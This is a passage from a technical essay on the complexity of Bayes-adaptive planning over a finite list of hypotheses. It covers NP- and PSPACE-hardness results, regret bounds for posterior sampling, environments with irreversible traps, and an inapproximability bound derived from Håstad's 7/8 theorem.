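$$w_1:w_2:w_3=4^{d_1}:1:4^{-d_2}.$$

After $t$ questions, there are $(t+1)^2$ possible beliefs. Ten questions can produce about a million histories but only 121 beliefs, because the order of the answers doesn't affect the belief.

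The order does matter if the reliability of the answers changes over time. Suppose the odds that an answer is correct are 2 to 1 at the first step, then 3 to 1, 5 to 1, 7 to 1 and so on through the primes. Each answer leaves its own prime factor in the ratios, so no two histories lead to the same belief, and ten questions produce $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ beliefs. Three hypotheses can therefore produce exponentially many beliefs, although many are nearly equal, which approximate algorithms can exploit.

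A single observation can make the agent less certain. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) describes the model as one in which the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty, never increases. This is true on average but not for each observation, as the paper's own example shows. A deck of three cards contains either two 1s and a 2 or two 2s and a 1, with prior probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. If the agent draws a 1, the probabilities become 2/5 and 3/5, and the entropy rises from 0.81 to 0.97 bits. Averaged over both possible draws, weighted by their probabilities, the entropy falls to 0.75 bits.

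With a Dirichlet prior the set of reachable beliefs can be infinite. Such a prior, which Arumugam and Singh describe as standard in classic work on Bayes-adaptive MDPs, covers every possible set of transition probabilities. The agent stores its belief as a table of positive counts $\alpha$, one for each transition, and predicts

$$\Pr(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\alpha_{sas'}}{\sum_{x}\alpha_{sax}}.$$

When the agent sees a transition, it adds 1 to the corresponding count. This update is simple, but the total count grows on every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier belief. Two beliefs can differ even when they give the same prediction. Counts of (2, 1) and (4, 2) both give the first outcome a probability of 2/3, but after that outcome occurs, its probability rises to 3/4 with the first set of counts and 5/7 with the second. The complexity results below assume an explicit prior instead.

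### Three questions about the same model

A planner can look for the policy with the best expected value under the prior, a policy that works under every hypothesis, or the best policy without memory. In the two-button example, suppose the prior on hypothesis X is 0.9. Pressing A then gives the best expected value, 0.9. No policy is certain to succeed under both hypotheses. Choosing a button by coin flip succeeds with probability 1/2 under either hypothesis, and no policy can guarantee more.

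The table gives the complexity of each question when the hypotheses are listed explicitly and the deadline is polynomial in the input size. "Without memory" means the policy uses only the current state and the step number.

| Question | Deterministic hypotheses | Random transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected value | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Certain success under every hypothesis | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
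| Best worst-case value | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Best expected value without memory | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Best worst-case value without memory | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE.

### Random transitions

In the 1987 proof that POMDPs are PSPACE-hard, the agent cannot see which clause the environment drew or whether the values set so far have made that clause true. The choice of clause is fixed, but whether the clause is true can change during the run, so a Bayes-adaptive MDP has to make that visible. The clause problem meets this requirement by ending the run as soon as the clause becomes true. Each of the $m$ clauses is now one hypothesis, and the agent and the coin take turns setting the variables as before.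 If a value makes the true hypothesis's clause true, the agent goes to a goal state and earns 1. If the variables run out first, it goes to a dead end and earns nothing.

An agent that is still playing learns that its clause is not yet true. This doesn't help, because the agent only has to choose another value when its clause is not yet true, so its policy can assume this from the start. As in the 1987 proof, the optimal value is 1 exactly when the quantified formula is true.

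Without universal variables, the clause problem is deterministic, and its value is the largest fraction of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. For the three clauses $x_1$, $(\neg x_1\vee x_2)$ and $\neg x_2$, that fraction is 2/3.

A version of this reduction appears in Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), which studies software or robots that help a user whose goal is hidden. In one example, an assistant opens doors for someone walking through a building. The user's goal is the fixed unknown, and everything else is visible. Fern and Tadepalli prove that planning for the assistant is PSPACE-complete "even in domains with deterministic dynamics".

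This is consistent with the table, because in Fern and Tadepalli's model the user may act at random, and the user is part of the assistant's environment. In the proof, the user's random choices replace the coin flips. They also conclude that any POMDP can be encoded as a problem of this kind. This holds for the yes-or-no value problem, but their reduction does not turn a policy for one model into a policy for the other. They concede that the hard instances are "quite pathological", because the user's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

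They then restrict the assistant to suggesting the user's next action. The user follows the suggestion if it suits the goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. Planning remains PSPACE-complete if the environment is random. But if the user has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal, a suggestion cannot change what the user does or what the assistant learns. The assistant then faces no trade-off between helping now and learning for later, and a simple rule is optimal.

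In the intermediate case, the environment is deterministic and the user may have up to $k$ acceptable actions, for a fixed $k\ge2$. Minimising the worst-case number of rejected suggestions is then NP-complete. The problem is in NP because an optimal policy for $G$ goals can be written as a tree with at most $G^{1+\log_2 k}$ leaves, which is 10,000 for 100 goals and $k=2$.

### Deterministic hypotheses

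Safra and Tennenholtz (1994), in *On Planning while Learning*, study an agent that must reach a goal whichever of several deterministic hypotheses is true. In their first example, there are two hypotheses, and the agent cannot succeed because the only action that reaches the goal under the first leaves it stranded under the second. They then add a test whose visible result differs between the two hypotheses, and an action that reverses the test. The agent can now test, return to the start and take the right route.

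If a successful plan exists, so does a short one that is easy to check. If the agent takes more than $|S|$ steps without ruling out a hypothesis, it must have visited some state twice with the same belief, so it can skip the steps in between. With $m$ hypotheses, it can rule some out fewer than $m$ times, so $m|S|$ steps are enough. A deterministic policy produces one history under each deterministic hypothesis, so the whole plan fits in a table of $m$ histories with at most $m|S|$ steps each. For 20 hypotheses and 50 states, the table has at most 20,000 entries. To check the plan, one runs it once under each hypothesis.

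The same argument shows that deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected value is in NP. With a deadline of $H$ steps, the policy needs at most $mH$ entries, and its value is the weighted average of $m$ runs, one for each hypothesis. The argument fails when hypotheses include coin flips, because a single hypothesis with $u$ coin flips can produce $2^u$ histories.

Finding a plan is still NP-hard. Safra and Tennenholtz start from a formula with $n$ variables and three variables in each clause, and create two hypotheses for each variable, "$x_i$ is true" and "$x_i$ is false". In the first $n$ steps, the agent chooses a value for one variable per step. If it sets $x_i$ to true and the hypothesis "$x_i$ is false" holds, it reaches the goal at once. An agent that has not reached the goal can rule that hypothesis out, so after $n$ steps the remaining hypotheses match the assignment it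 chose.

The agent must then handle the clauses one at a time. For each clause, it picks one of the seven combinations of values that satisfy the clause. If the pick contradicts the true hypothesis, the agent enters a state it can never leave. A plan that works under all $2n$ hypotheses must make picks that agree with every surviving hypothesis, so such a plan exists only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

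The proof depends on the agent being unable to leave that trap. The true hypothesis fixes only one variable, and each three-variable clause can be satisfied whichever value that variable has. If the agent could leave the trap and choose again, it would always succeed, even if the formula had no satisfying assignment.

Safra and Tennenholtz also consider actions that change which hypothesis is true, according to a known deterministic rule. The argument for cutting out loops then fails, but the table of histories is still short if the deadline is polynomial. Planning under such a deadline is therefore in NP because nothing is random, whether or not the unknown stays fixed. The result also depends on an explicit list of states. If a compact description represents exponentially many states, finding a plan of polynomial length is NP-hard even with only one hypothesis.

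### One policy for every hypothesis

If the agent wants to be certain of success under every hypothesis, the prior doesn't matter as long as it gives each hypothesis a positive probability. Bordais and Raskin show that the same holds for success with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the least likely hypothesis has probability $w_{\min}$ and a policy succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ on average, it succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta/w_{\min}$ under each hypothesis. With $w_{\min}=0.01$, an average success probability of 0.9999 guarantees at least 0.99 under every hypothesis.

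When the required probability of success is below 1, the worst-case and Bayesian standards differ. Bordais and Raskin prove that the best worst-case value equals the lowest Bayes-optimal value over all possible priors. With two buttons and probability $p$ on X, the Bayes-optimal value is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is lowest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac12$. A policy must randomise to guarantee this value in the worst case, whereas a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise.

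Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that a randomising planner needs to mix at most $m$ deterministic policies when there are $m$ hypotheses. They use this to prove that the worst-case problem stays in PSPACE even when part of the state is hidden. In the deterministic case, Bovy and colleagues place the problem in NP, using a certificate that lists the $m$ policies and a linear program that finds the best weights for them.

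Bovy and colleagues prove that the worst-case problem can be PSPACE-hard even when the agent knows every transition and the only unknown is a fixed assignment of labels to states. They take the 1987 construction, give the states for each clause their own set of labels, and create further environments by shifting these sets from clause to clause. An agent that sees a label from the first set could then be in a state for any of the clauses.

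### Planning without memory

A memoryless policy, which ignores the past, is easier to write down and apply. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) defines its problem as finding the memoryless policy with the best return averaged over the hypotheses. This problem is NP-hard. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) credit that result to Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch for infinite horizons and to Steimle and colleagues for finite ones.

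The clause problem without universal variables shows why. Each variable comes up in its own visible state, so memory doesn't help, and finding the best memoryless policy means finding the best assignment. With a deadline, the problem of finding the best memoryless policy is also in NP, because some deterministic policy is always optimal among memoryless policies and has a short description. NP is a lower class than PSPACE, but solving this problem may not give the Bayes-optimal policy. A memoryless policy can use earlier evidence only if the current state shows it, so its value may be lower.

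The worst-case version is harder because the agent may need to coordinate random choices made at different times. Suppose the agent makes two presses, each of button A or button B. Only AA succeeds under two of the four hypotheses, and only BB succeeds under the other two. After the first press, the agent sees a red or blue lamp. The colour depends on the button pressed, but the two hypotheses in each pair match colours to buttons in opposite ways. An agent with memory can flip one coin to choose between AA and BB, which succeeds with probability 1/2 under every hypothesis. An agent without memory cannot tell from the lamp which button it pressed, so it has to randomize the second press independently and can guarantee a success probability of only 1/4.

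Bovy and colleagues use this difficulty to prove ∃ℝ-hardness, treating the agent at different steps as teammates who cannot coordinate. More memory can therefore make planning easier. If the agent observes nothing and has at least as many memory states as there are hypotheses, the problem is only NP-complete, because the agent can choose one of $m$ lists of actions at the start and remember its choice.

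A policy that must succeed under every hypothesis may need many memory states. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct a family of problems with $n$ pairs of hypotheses, in which a series of random moves rules out one hypothesis from each pair. The agent then has exactly $n$ guesses to name the true one, so it must remember which of the $2^n$ possible sets survived. This takes at least $2^n$ memory states. A controller in the form of a state diagram therefore cannot be small, but a short program can still carry out the policy, because it only has to store $n$ bits and guess the survivors in order.

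### Planning without a deadline

A fixed unknown makes a big difference when the agent has unlimited time and its goal is to reach some state or satisfy some other condition on the whole infinite run.

| Question | General POMDP | Fixed unknown, visible states |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the goal with probability 1? | EXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Can it satisfy a general long-run condition with probability 1? | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
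| Can it reach the goal with probability as close to 1 as it likes? | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
| What is the best success probability, approximately? | Undecidable | In PSPACE or EXPSPACE |

EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024) give the result for general conditions in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*. There is no such contrast for discounted reward, since an algorithm can approximate it in any POMDP.

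*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two card games that show the difference between the first and third questions. In one, a card is missing from a deck of 52, and the agent may look at a random card as often as it likes before guessing once which card is missing. It is certain to be right if it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 looks on average. In the other, the deck has one duplicate card, which the agent must identify. It can look for a long time and guess the card that came up most often, but there is always a small chance that the guess is wrong.

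For success with probability 1, only the set of surviving hypotheses matters, and this set can only shrink. The algorithm of van der Vegt and colleagues handles one set at a time, treating every transition that rules out a hypothesis as an exit. It calls itself on the smaller set to check whether the exit is good, then solves the remaining problem, which has polynomial size. The calls are nested at most $m$ deep, so the algorithm needs only polynomial memory. In a general POMDP, the set of possible hidden states can grow again, so this recursion would not work.

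Noisy evidence may never rule out a hypothesis completely, but Bordais and Raskin show that after enough informative steps, some hypothesis almost certainly has a very low probability. The algorithm can then drop it, because removing a hypothesis of probability $\delta$ changes the best value by at most $\delta$. It repeats this until one hypothesis is left, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. If the hypotheses' transition probabilities may differ by exponentially small amounts, the agent may need exponentially many observations to tell them apart, and the memory bound rises from PSPACE to EXPSPACE.

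Some of these questions are easier when there are few hypotheses. For any fixed number of hypotheses, Chatterjee and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for deciding whether success with probability 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, is possible. Bordais and Raskin show that approximating the best expected success probability is NP-hard even with two hypotheses. However, their version of the problem lets the required precision be exponentially fine, so their result does not rule out a fast algorithm with a constant error.

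## Why is near-optimal behaviour tractable when mistakes can be undone?

An agent that can undo its mistakes does not have to plan all its learning in advance. It can act on a guess about the environment, see what happens and revise the guess. Each wrong guess loses the agent a limited amount of reward, and over a long enough run these losses become a negligible share of the total reward. Simple algorithms of this kind run in polynomial time and come close to the Bayes-optimal value without computing the Bayes-optimal policy.

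### Posterior sampling

The best-known example is posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). It adapts an idea that Thompson published in 1933, and Strens first proposed it for MDPs in 2000. With an explicit prior, it works as follows:

1. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with the probabilities given by its current belief.
2. It computes the best policy for that hypothesis by dynamic programming, as if it knew the hypothesis to be true.
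3. It follows this policy for a while. This stretch of time is an episode.
4. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule on the transitions it has seen, then returns to step 1.

In each episode, the agent solves one ordinary MDP, and each belief update takes about $m$ multiplications. The agent never plans over its future beliefs, which is the part of Bayesian planning that can take exponential time.

Suppose the clause problem without coin flips starts again after every run, with the same hidden clause. The agent draws a clause it has not ruled out and sets the variables to make that clause true. If the run fails, the drawn clause is not the hidden one, so the agent fails at most $m-1$ times. With 10 clauses and 1,000 runs, it succeeds at least 991 times. Doing as well as possible on the first run would require finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, which is NP-hard,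 but the agent doesn't need to do this to succeed on nearly every run.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for episodes of fixed length $H$. After each episode the environment returns the agent to a starting state, but the true hypothesis stays the same. For any prior, the expected total regret after $T$ steps is at most of order

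$$H\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log(|S||A|T)}.$$

The proof uses the fact that, given everything the agent has seen, the true hypothesis $M$ and the drawn hypothesis $M'$ have the same probability distribution at the start of an episode. On average, the best value under $M'$ therefore equals the best value under $M$. If $\mu$ is the best policy for $M'$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_M^*-V_M^{\mu}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M'}^{\mu}-V_M^{\mu}\big].$$

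The left side is the regret of the episode, which depends on an optimal policy the agent does not know. The right side depends only on the policy the agent follows, and compares its value under the drawn hypothesis with its true value. These values can differ only if the drawn and true hypotheses differ on transitions along the agent's path, and the agent collects data on exactly those transitions.

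A rough calculation gives the size of the bound. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is of order $\sqrt{|S|/N}$, and it can reduce the reward by up to $H$ times that amount. Over $T$ steps spread across $|S||A|$ pairs, the $1/\sqrt N$ terms sum to at most $2\sqrt{|S||A|T}$. Multiplying by $H\sqrt{|S|}$ gives the bound, apart from the logarithm.

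*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) reduced the leading term to about $H\sqrt{|S||A|T}$, again for any prior. The result also covers transition probabilities that change between steps within an episode, and for such problems it matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 20 steps, the older bound falls to 0.1 per step after about 8 million steps and the new leading term after about 800,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goo and Hong caution that drawing exactly from the belief may be hard for a general prior, but it is easy when the prior is an explicit list.

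In these problems, the reset undoes mistakes. An agent that falls into a trap loses at most the reward from the rest of the episode, and it starts the next one with more information.

### Learning without resets

Without resets, an agent can recover from a mistake only if the environment has a path back. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) illustrates this with a three-state version of the two-button problem, in which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $T/2$. An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes its diameter $D$ finite. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) describes weakly communicating MDPs as the most general class for which finite-time regret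 bounds are plausible. This claim is about guarantees for a whole class, so a particular prior with traps can still allow low regret, as the two-button problem does when a quick test is available.

The diameter $D$ limits how much reward an agent can lose through a mistake. A bad policy may leave the agent in the worst possible state, but once the agent recognises the mistake, it can reach any other state in at most $D$ steps on average, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step. Many bounds instead use the span $\sigma$, the largest difference in long-run total reward between any two starting states. The span is never larger than the diameter.

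UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and follows the best policy for the most favourable of them. Its regret is of order $D|S|\sqrt{|A|T}$, up to logarithms. The time this bound requires for a given average regret grows with the square of $D$, so if mistakes take ten times as long to undo, the agent may need a hundred times as long to learn.

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, adapted posterior sampling to problems without resets. Their agent draws a new hypothesis when the current episode has lasted one step longer than the previous one, or when it has doubled its number of visits to some state-action pair. If every hypothesis is weakly communicating with a span of at most $\sigma$, the expected regret is at most

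$$(\sigma+1)\sqrt{2|S||A|T\log T}+49\,\sigma|S|\sqrt{|A|T\log(|A|T)}.$$

The agent solves at most $\sqrt{2|S||A|T\log T}$ MDPs, or about 23,500 in a million steps with 10 states and 2 actions. It can solve them approximately, because an error of up to $1/(k+1)$ in the $k$-th solution leaves the order of the bound unchanged.

The rule about episode length repairs a mistake in an earlier proof by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2015). They assumed that the true and drawn hypotheses have the same best reward on average at every time step, even when the length of an episode depends on what happens in it. Osband and Van Roy give a counterexample with one state, one action and a reward that is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. An episode ends when the agent receives a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps. If the agent draws "always 0" and the truth is "always 1", the episode lasts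 one step, but in the opposite case it lasts 1,000. Over the first 1,000 steps, the total best rewards under the true and drawn hypotheses therefore differ by almost 250 on average. The rule of Ouyang and colleagues fixes an upper limit on the length of each episode before the agent draws the hypothesis.

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that for most continuous priors, including Dirichlet priors, probably no finite $\sigma$ covers every MDP the prior allows, so the bound may not hold. An explicit list of weakly communicating hypotheses avoids this problem, because $\sigma$ is then the largest of $m$ finite numbers. Fruit and colleagues also propose an optimistic algorithm that needs no bound on the span. It can handle states that appear in the description but that the agent can never reach,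 whereas UCRL2 may keep trying to reach them forever. Fruit and colleagues still assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes traps.

### From low regret to near-Bayes-optimal value

A bound on regret also bounds the additive error, because the Bayes-optimal policy cannot beat the informed agent.

Let $g_i$ be the best long-run average reward under hypothesis $i$, and let $\bar g=\sum_i w_i g_i$. Under hypothesis $i$, no policy has an expected total above $Tg_i+\sigma$ over $T$ steps. This applies to the Bayes-optimal policy as well, so its expected total under the prior is at most $T\bar g+\sigma$. An agent with expected regret $R(T)$ earns $T\bar g-R(T)$. Its average reward per step therefore falls short of the Bayes-optimal average by at most

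$$\frac{R(T)+\sigma}{T}.$$

If $R(T)$ grows like $\sqrt T$, this shortfall goes to zero.

The same argument works for discounted reward, which is equivalent to a run that stops after a random number of steps $N$ with mean $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose that $R(t)\le c\sqrt t$ for every $t$. The normalised regret is then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[R(N)]\le(1-\gamma)\,c\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[N]}=c\sqrt{1-\gamma},$$

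and the additive error is at most $c\sqrt{1-\gamma}+(1-\gamma)\sigma$. For the algorithm of Ouyang and colleagues, $c$ is of order $\sigma|S|\sqrt{|A|}$, ignoring logarithms. An additive error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires an effective lifetime of order $\sigma^2|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^2$, and the computing time is polynomial in the same quantities and in $m$.

This is fast only if the span is not very large. Consider a staircase of 20 steps on which each attempt to climb a step succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise drops the agent to the bottom. The agent can always try again, but it needs about 2.1 million attempts on average to reach the top. In general, a staircase with $k$ steps has only $k+1$ states but a diameter of $2^{k+1}-2$.

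The guarantee is also of little use for short lifetimes, even when every mistake can be undone. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with $n+1$ levers. The first always gives a reward of $1-\epsilon$, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give 0. For small $\epsilon$ and a short lifetime, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the first lever every time. Posterior sampling never pulls it, because under every hypothesis some other lever is better. With $n=100$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the Bayes-optimal value is 0.99, while an agent that draws a new hypothesis after every pull gets about 0.10. At $\gamma=0.9999$ that agent's value rises to 0.995, because it has time to find the best lever and use it. Osband and colleagues likewise say that PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation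 of the Bayes-optimal policy.

### The exploration bonus

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, compare their algorithm with the Bayes-optimal policy directly. It assumes a Dirichlet prior with counts $\alpha$, which add up to $\alpha_0(s,a)$ for each state-action pair. The agent plans $H$ steps ahead as if its current average prediction were the true MDP, but adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions:

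$$\tilde V_H(s)=\max_a\Big\{\frac{\beta}{1+\alpha_0(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}\frac{\alpha_{sas'}}{\alpha_0(s,a)}\big[r(s')+\tilde V_{H-1}(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

The counts stay fixed during planning, so this is an ordinary MDP that dynamic programming can solve. One more observation changes the predicted probabilities for an action by at most $2/(1+\alpha_0)$ in total. With $\beta=2H^2$, the bonus is large enough to cover anything the agent could gain from learning within $H$ steps, so the agent never underestimates the Bayes-optimal value. As the counts grow, the bonus shrinks and the overestimate disappears.

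A step is bad if the agent's expected reward over the next $H$ steps is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best it could achieve from its current state and belief. Kolter and Ng prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of bad steps is at most of order

$$\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}.$$

With 10 states, 2 actions, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$ (a tenth of the maximum reward), this is 20 million, not counting the logarithm and the constant.

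They also prove that an agent whose bonus shrinks this quickly may never find the best policy for the true hypothesis. In their example, one lever gives random rewards and another gives a fixed reward slightly lower than the first lever's average. After some low rewards from the first lever, the agent may choose the second forever. This does not contradict their guarantee, because further tests of the first lever may lose more reward than they gain within $H$ steps.

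The guarantee limits the number of bad steps but not how much reward they lose. This matters less in an MDP with diameter $D$, because the best $H$-step reward from one state is at most $D$ lower than from any other. A bad step that leads into a trap may lose the agent all its future reward, but the agent's later steps don't count as bad because it can do no better from inside the trap.

### A trap with three states

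One example environment has three states, Start, Heaven and Hell, with rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0 per step. At Start the agent can stay or press one of $k$ buttons. One button leads to Heaven and the others lead to Hell, and the agent can never leave either state. There are $k$ equally likely hypotheses about which button leads to Heaven.

| Agent | Value with 2 buttons | Value with 100 buttons |
|---|---|---|
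| Informed agent | 1 | 1 |
| Bayes-optimal policy (stay forever) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Optimism | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Under every hypothesis, the best policy is to press the good button. A posterior-sampling agent draws a hypothesis and presses the corresponding button on its first step. An optimistic agent also presses a button, because it considers all the hypotheses plausible and each offers a value of 1. Neither value in the table depends on the discount factor, so a longer lifetime does not help. The agent learns from a single press whether it guessed right, but it can no longer use that information.

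The same thing happens if the agent can take a safe test first. Posterior sampling never tests, because an agent that already knew the environment would have no reason to. In the two-button problem with $\gamma=0.99$ and a 10-step test, posterior sampling gets 0.5, while an agent that tests first gets about 0.90.

The exploration bonus also leads the agent to press. Suppose there are two buttons, and the agent knows everything except where they lead. For each button, it has a count of 1 for Heaven and 1 for Hell. In the discounted version with $\gamma=0.9$, staying forever is worth 9 before normalisation, and pressing is worth 5 plus the bonus, which is $\beta/3$. The agent therefore presses whenever $\beta$ is above 12. Kolter and Ng's formula gives $\beta=200$ for $H=10$, a comparable horizon. Pressing reduces the agent's expected reward from 9 to 5, but it counts as only one bad step.

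Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) acknowledge this problem with counting bad steps in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, noting that in some environments an agent minimises the count by entering a trap immediately, because no action is suboptimal after that. They regard this as a flaw in the criterion, not in the algorithms that score badly on it. Leike and colleagues make a similar point about asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is. Posterior sampling meets a version of this requirement even in environments with traps, but an agent that meets it has to explore every trap in case it contains something valuable.

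In this example, it is easy to see that the agent should stay at Start. But with many hypotheses and several decisions, finding the Bayes-optimal choice is NP-hard, and an agent without a mentor to warn it cannot rely on trial and error instead.

### A password that takes exponentially long to guess

An agent that can undo every mistake may still learn slowly. Suppose a door opens when the agent enters the correct password of $n$ binary digits, and all $2^n$ passwords are equally likely to be correct. A display shows the digits entered so far and goes blank after a wrong password. The agent can also clear the display at any time, which closes the door if it is open. The agent receives a reward of 1 on every step while the door is open and 0 otherwise.

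There are no traps here. The diameter is $n+1$, because the longest trip, from a wrong partial entry to the open door, takes one step to clear the display and $n$ steps to enter the password. But each failed attempt rules out only one password, so the agent needs $(2^n+1)/2$ attempts on average. For $n=20$, the diameter is 21, and finding the password takes about 10.5 million steps.

More computing power would not help, because any agent's probability of finding the password within $k$ attempts is at most $k/2^n$. The Bayes-optimal policy is easy to compute: try a new password each time and leave the door open after succeeding. Posterior sampling does this too. For $n=20$ and $\gamma=0.9999$, the informed agent's value is about 0.998, while the Bayes-optimal policy and posterior sampling both have a value of about 0.0005. Posterior sampling therefore has almost the largest possible regret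 relative to the informed agent, but zero additive error relative to the Bayes-optimal policy.

The example is consistent with the regret bounds because the display can show exponentially many different entries, so the environment has $2^n$ states. But it rules out a general bound that is polynomial in the diameter and the length of the password. An explicit prior also lists $2^n$ hypotheses, so the agent's learning time is polynomial in the length of its input. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for any finite list of environments, some algorithm takes a number of bad steps roughly proportional to the number of environments, and that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

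## How badly must a fast planner do when there are traps?

Posterior sampling runs in polynomial time and comes close to the Bayes-optimal value over a long lifetime, provided the agent can undo its mistakes. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any polynomial-time algorithm can do as well when there are traps. The hardness results she knew of ruled out only exactly optimal planning, and only in environments with random transitions. She later recorded a negative answer. Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time algorithm has an additive error of at least order $1/m$ on some problems with $m$ hypotheses, even if all of them are deterministic.

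Safra and Tennenholtz's 1994 reduction already implied a bound of this size. If the formula is satisfiable, some plan succeeds under all $m = 2n$ deterministic hypotheses. Otherwise, every plan fails under at least one of them, so with a uniform prior the best value is at most $1-1/m$. A planner with error below $1/m$ could therefore tell whether the formula is satisfiable.

With 1,000 hypotheses, this argument rules out only errors below 0.001, which most agents could tolerate. Older results for random transitions can leave an even smaller gap. Brice and colleagues prove that approximating the worst-case value is PSPACE-complete, but the required precision is part of the input. Their lower bound comes from the 1987 construction, where the gap may be exponentially small.

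Kosoy's question also needs an upper bound on the lifetime at which the guarantee starts to apply. With $m$ deterministic hypotheses, there are at most $(2^m-1)|S|$ pairs of belief and state. If the running time may grow with the effective lifetime $1/(1-\gamma)$, a planner has time for dynamic programming over all these pairs once the lifetime exceeds $2^m$. It would be Bayes-optimal in the limit of long lifetimes, but with 100 hypotheses that requires a lifetime of about $10^{30}$ steps. A useful guarantee has to apply at lifetimes polynomial in the size of the problem.

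Known theorems about formulas and graphs imply much stronger limits than $1/m$. These theorems are not about planning, so deriving each limit requires a small planning problem that connects the theorem to planning.

### One hidden clause

We use the clause problem without coin flips, for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ equally likely clauses, each containing exactly three different variables. The goal state, "win", now gives a reward of 1 on every step, and the dead end, "lose", gives 0. The agent can never leave either state.

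As before, the best value without discounting is the largest fraction of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. The agent makes at most $n$ choices before it wins, so discounting reduces this value by at most $n(1-\gamma)$. A lifetime of $100n$ steps, which is polynomial in the size of the formula, keeps the reduction below 0.01.

Each hypothesis contains exactly one trap, which is the wrong value for the last variable in its clause. An agent that knew the clause could still win after a wrong choice at either of the clause's earlier variables. An agent that falls into the trap gets no sign of it and moves on to the next variable, as it would after a harmless choice.

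For example, with three variables there are eight clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Suppose the formula contains all eight. Whatever value the agent gives $x_1$, it wins at once under four of the eight hypotheses. Its choice for $x_2$ wins under two of the remaining four, and its choice for $x_3$ wins under one of the remaining two. Every policy wins with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18=\tfrac78$, so planning does not help.

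In any such formula, an agent that flips a coin for each variable wins with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values makes a three-variable clause false. It can also reach 7/8 without randomising. Before setting each variable, it calculates, for each of the two values, its chance of winning if it flipped coins for all the later variables, and it picks the value with the better chance. A clause that is not yet true and has $r$ variables left to set would fail with probability $2^{-r}$, so the calculation takes one pass through the list of clauses. The chance starts at 7/8 and never falls, because the better value is at least as good as the average of the two.

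Unless P equals NP, no fast planner can guarantee a ratio above 7/8. This follows from Håstad's *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results*, which proves the same limit for polynomial-time algorithms that approximate the largest satisfiable number of clauses. The limit holds even for satisfiable formulas, as *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* points out. In the clause problem, it is therefore NP-hard to distinguish a value of 1 from a value of at most $7/8+\varepsilon$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. This raises the provable error from $1/m$ to almost 1/8, regardless of the number of hypotheses.

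The theorem builds on the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem of Arora and colleagues, which concerns a verifier that uses a small number of coin flips to choose which few bits of a long proof to read. For every problem in NP, a true statement has a proof that the verifier always accepts, while any attempted proof of a false statement fails a fixed share of the possible checks. If we treat the bits of the proof as variables and write each check as a few clauses, a false statement becomes a formula in which every assignment violates a fixed share of the clauses. In the clause problem, the agent writes the proof, and the hidden hypothesis is the verifier's choice of what to check. Because the verifier uses so few coin flips, the list of possible checks, and so the prior, has polynomial length.

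Håstad recounts that researchers reached 7/8 in stages. The first explicit limits, from 1993 and 1994, were 93/94 and 65/66, and the best before Håstad's was 77/80. Each would have given a weaker limit for the clause problem.

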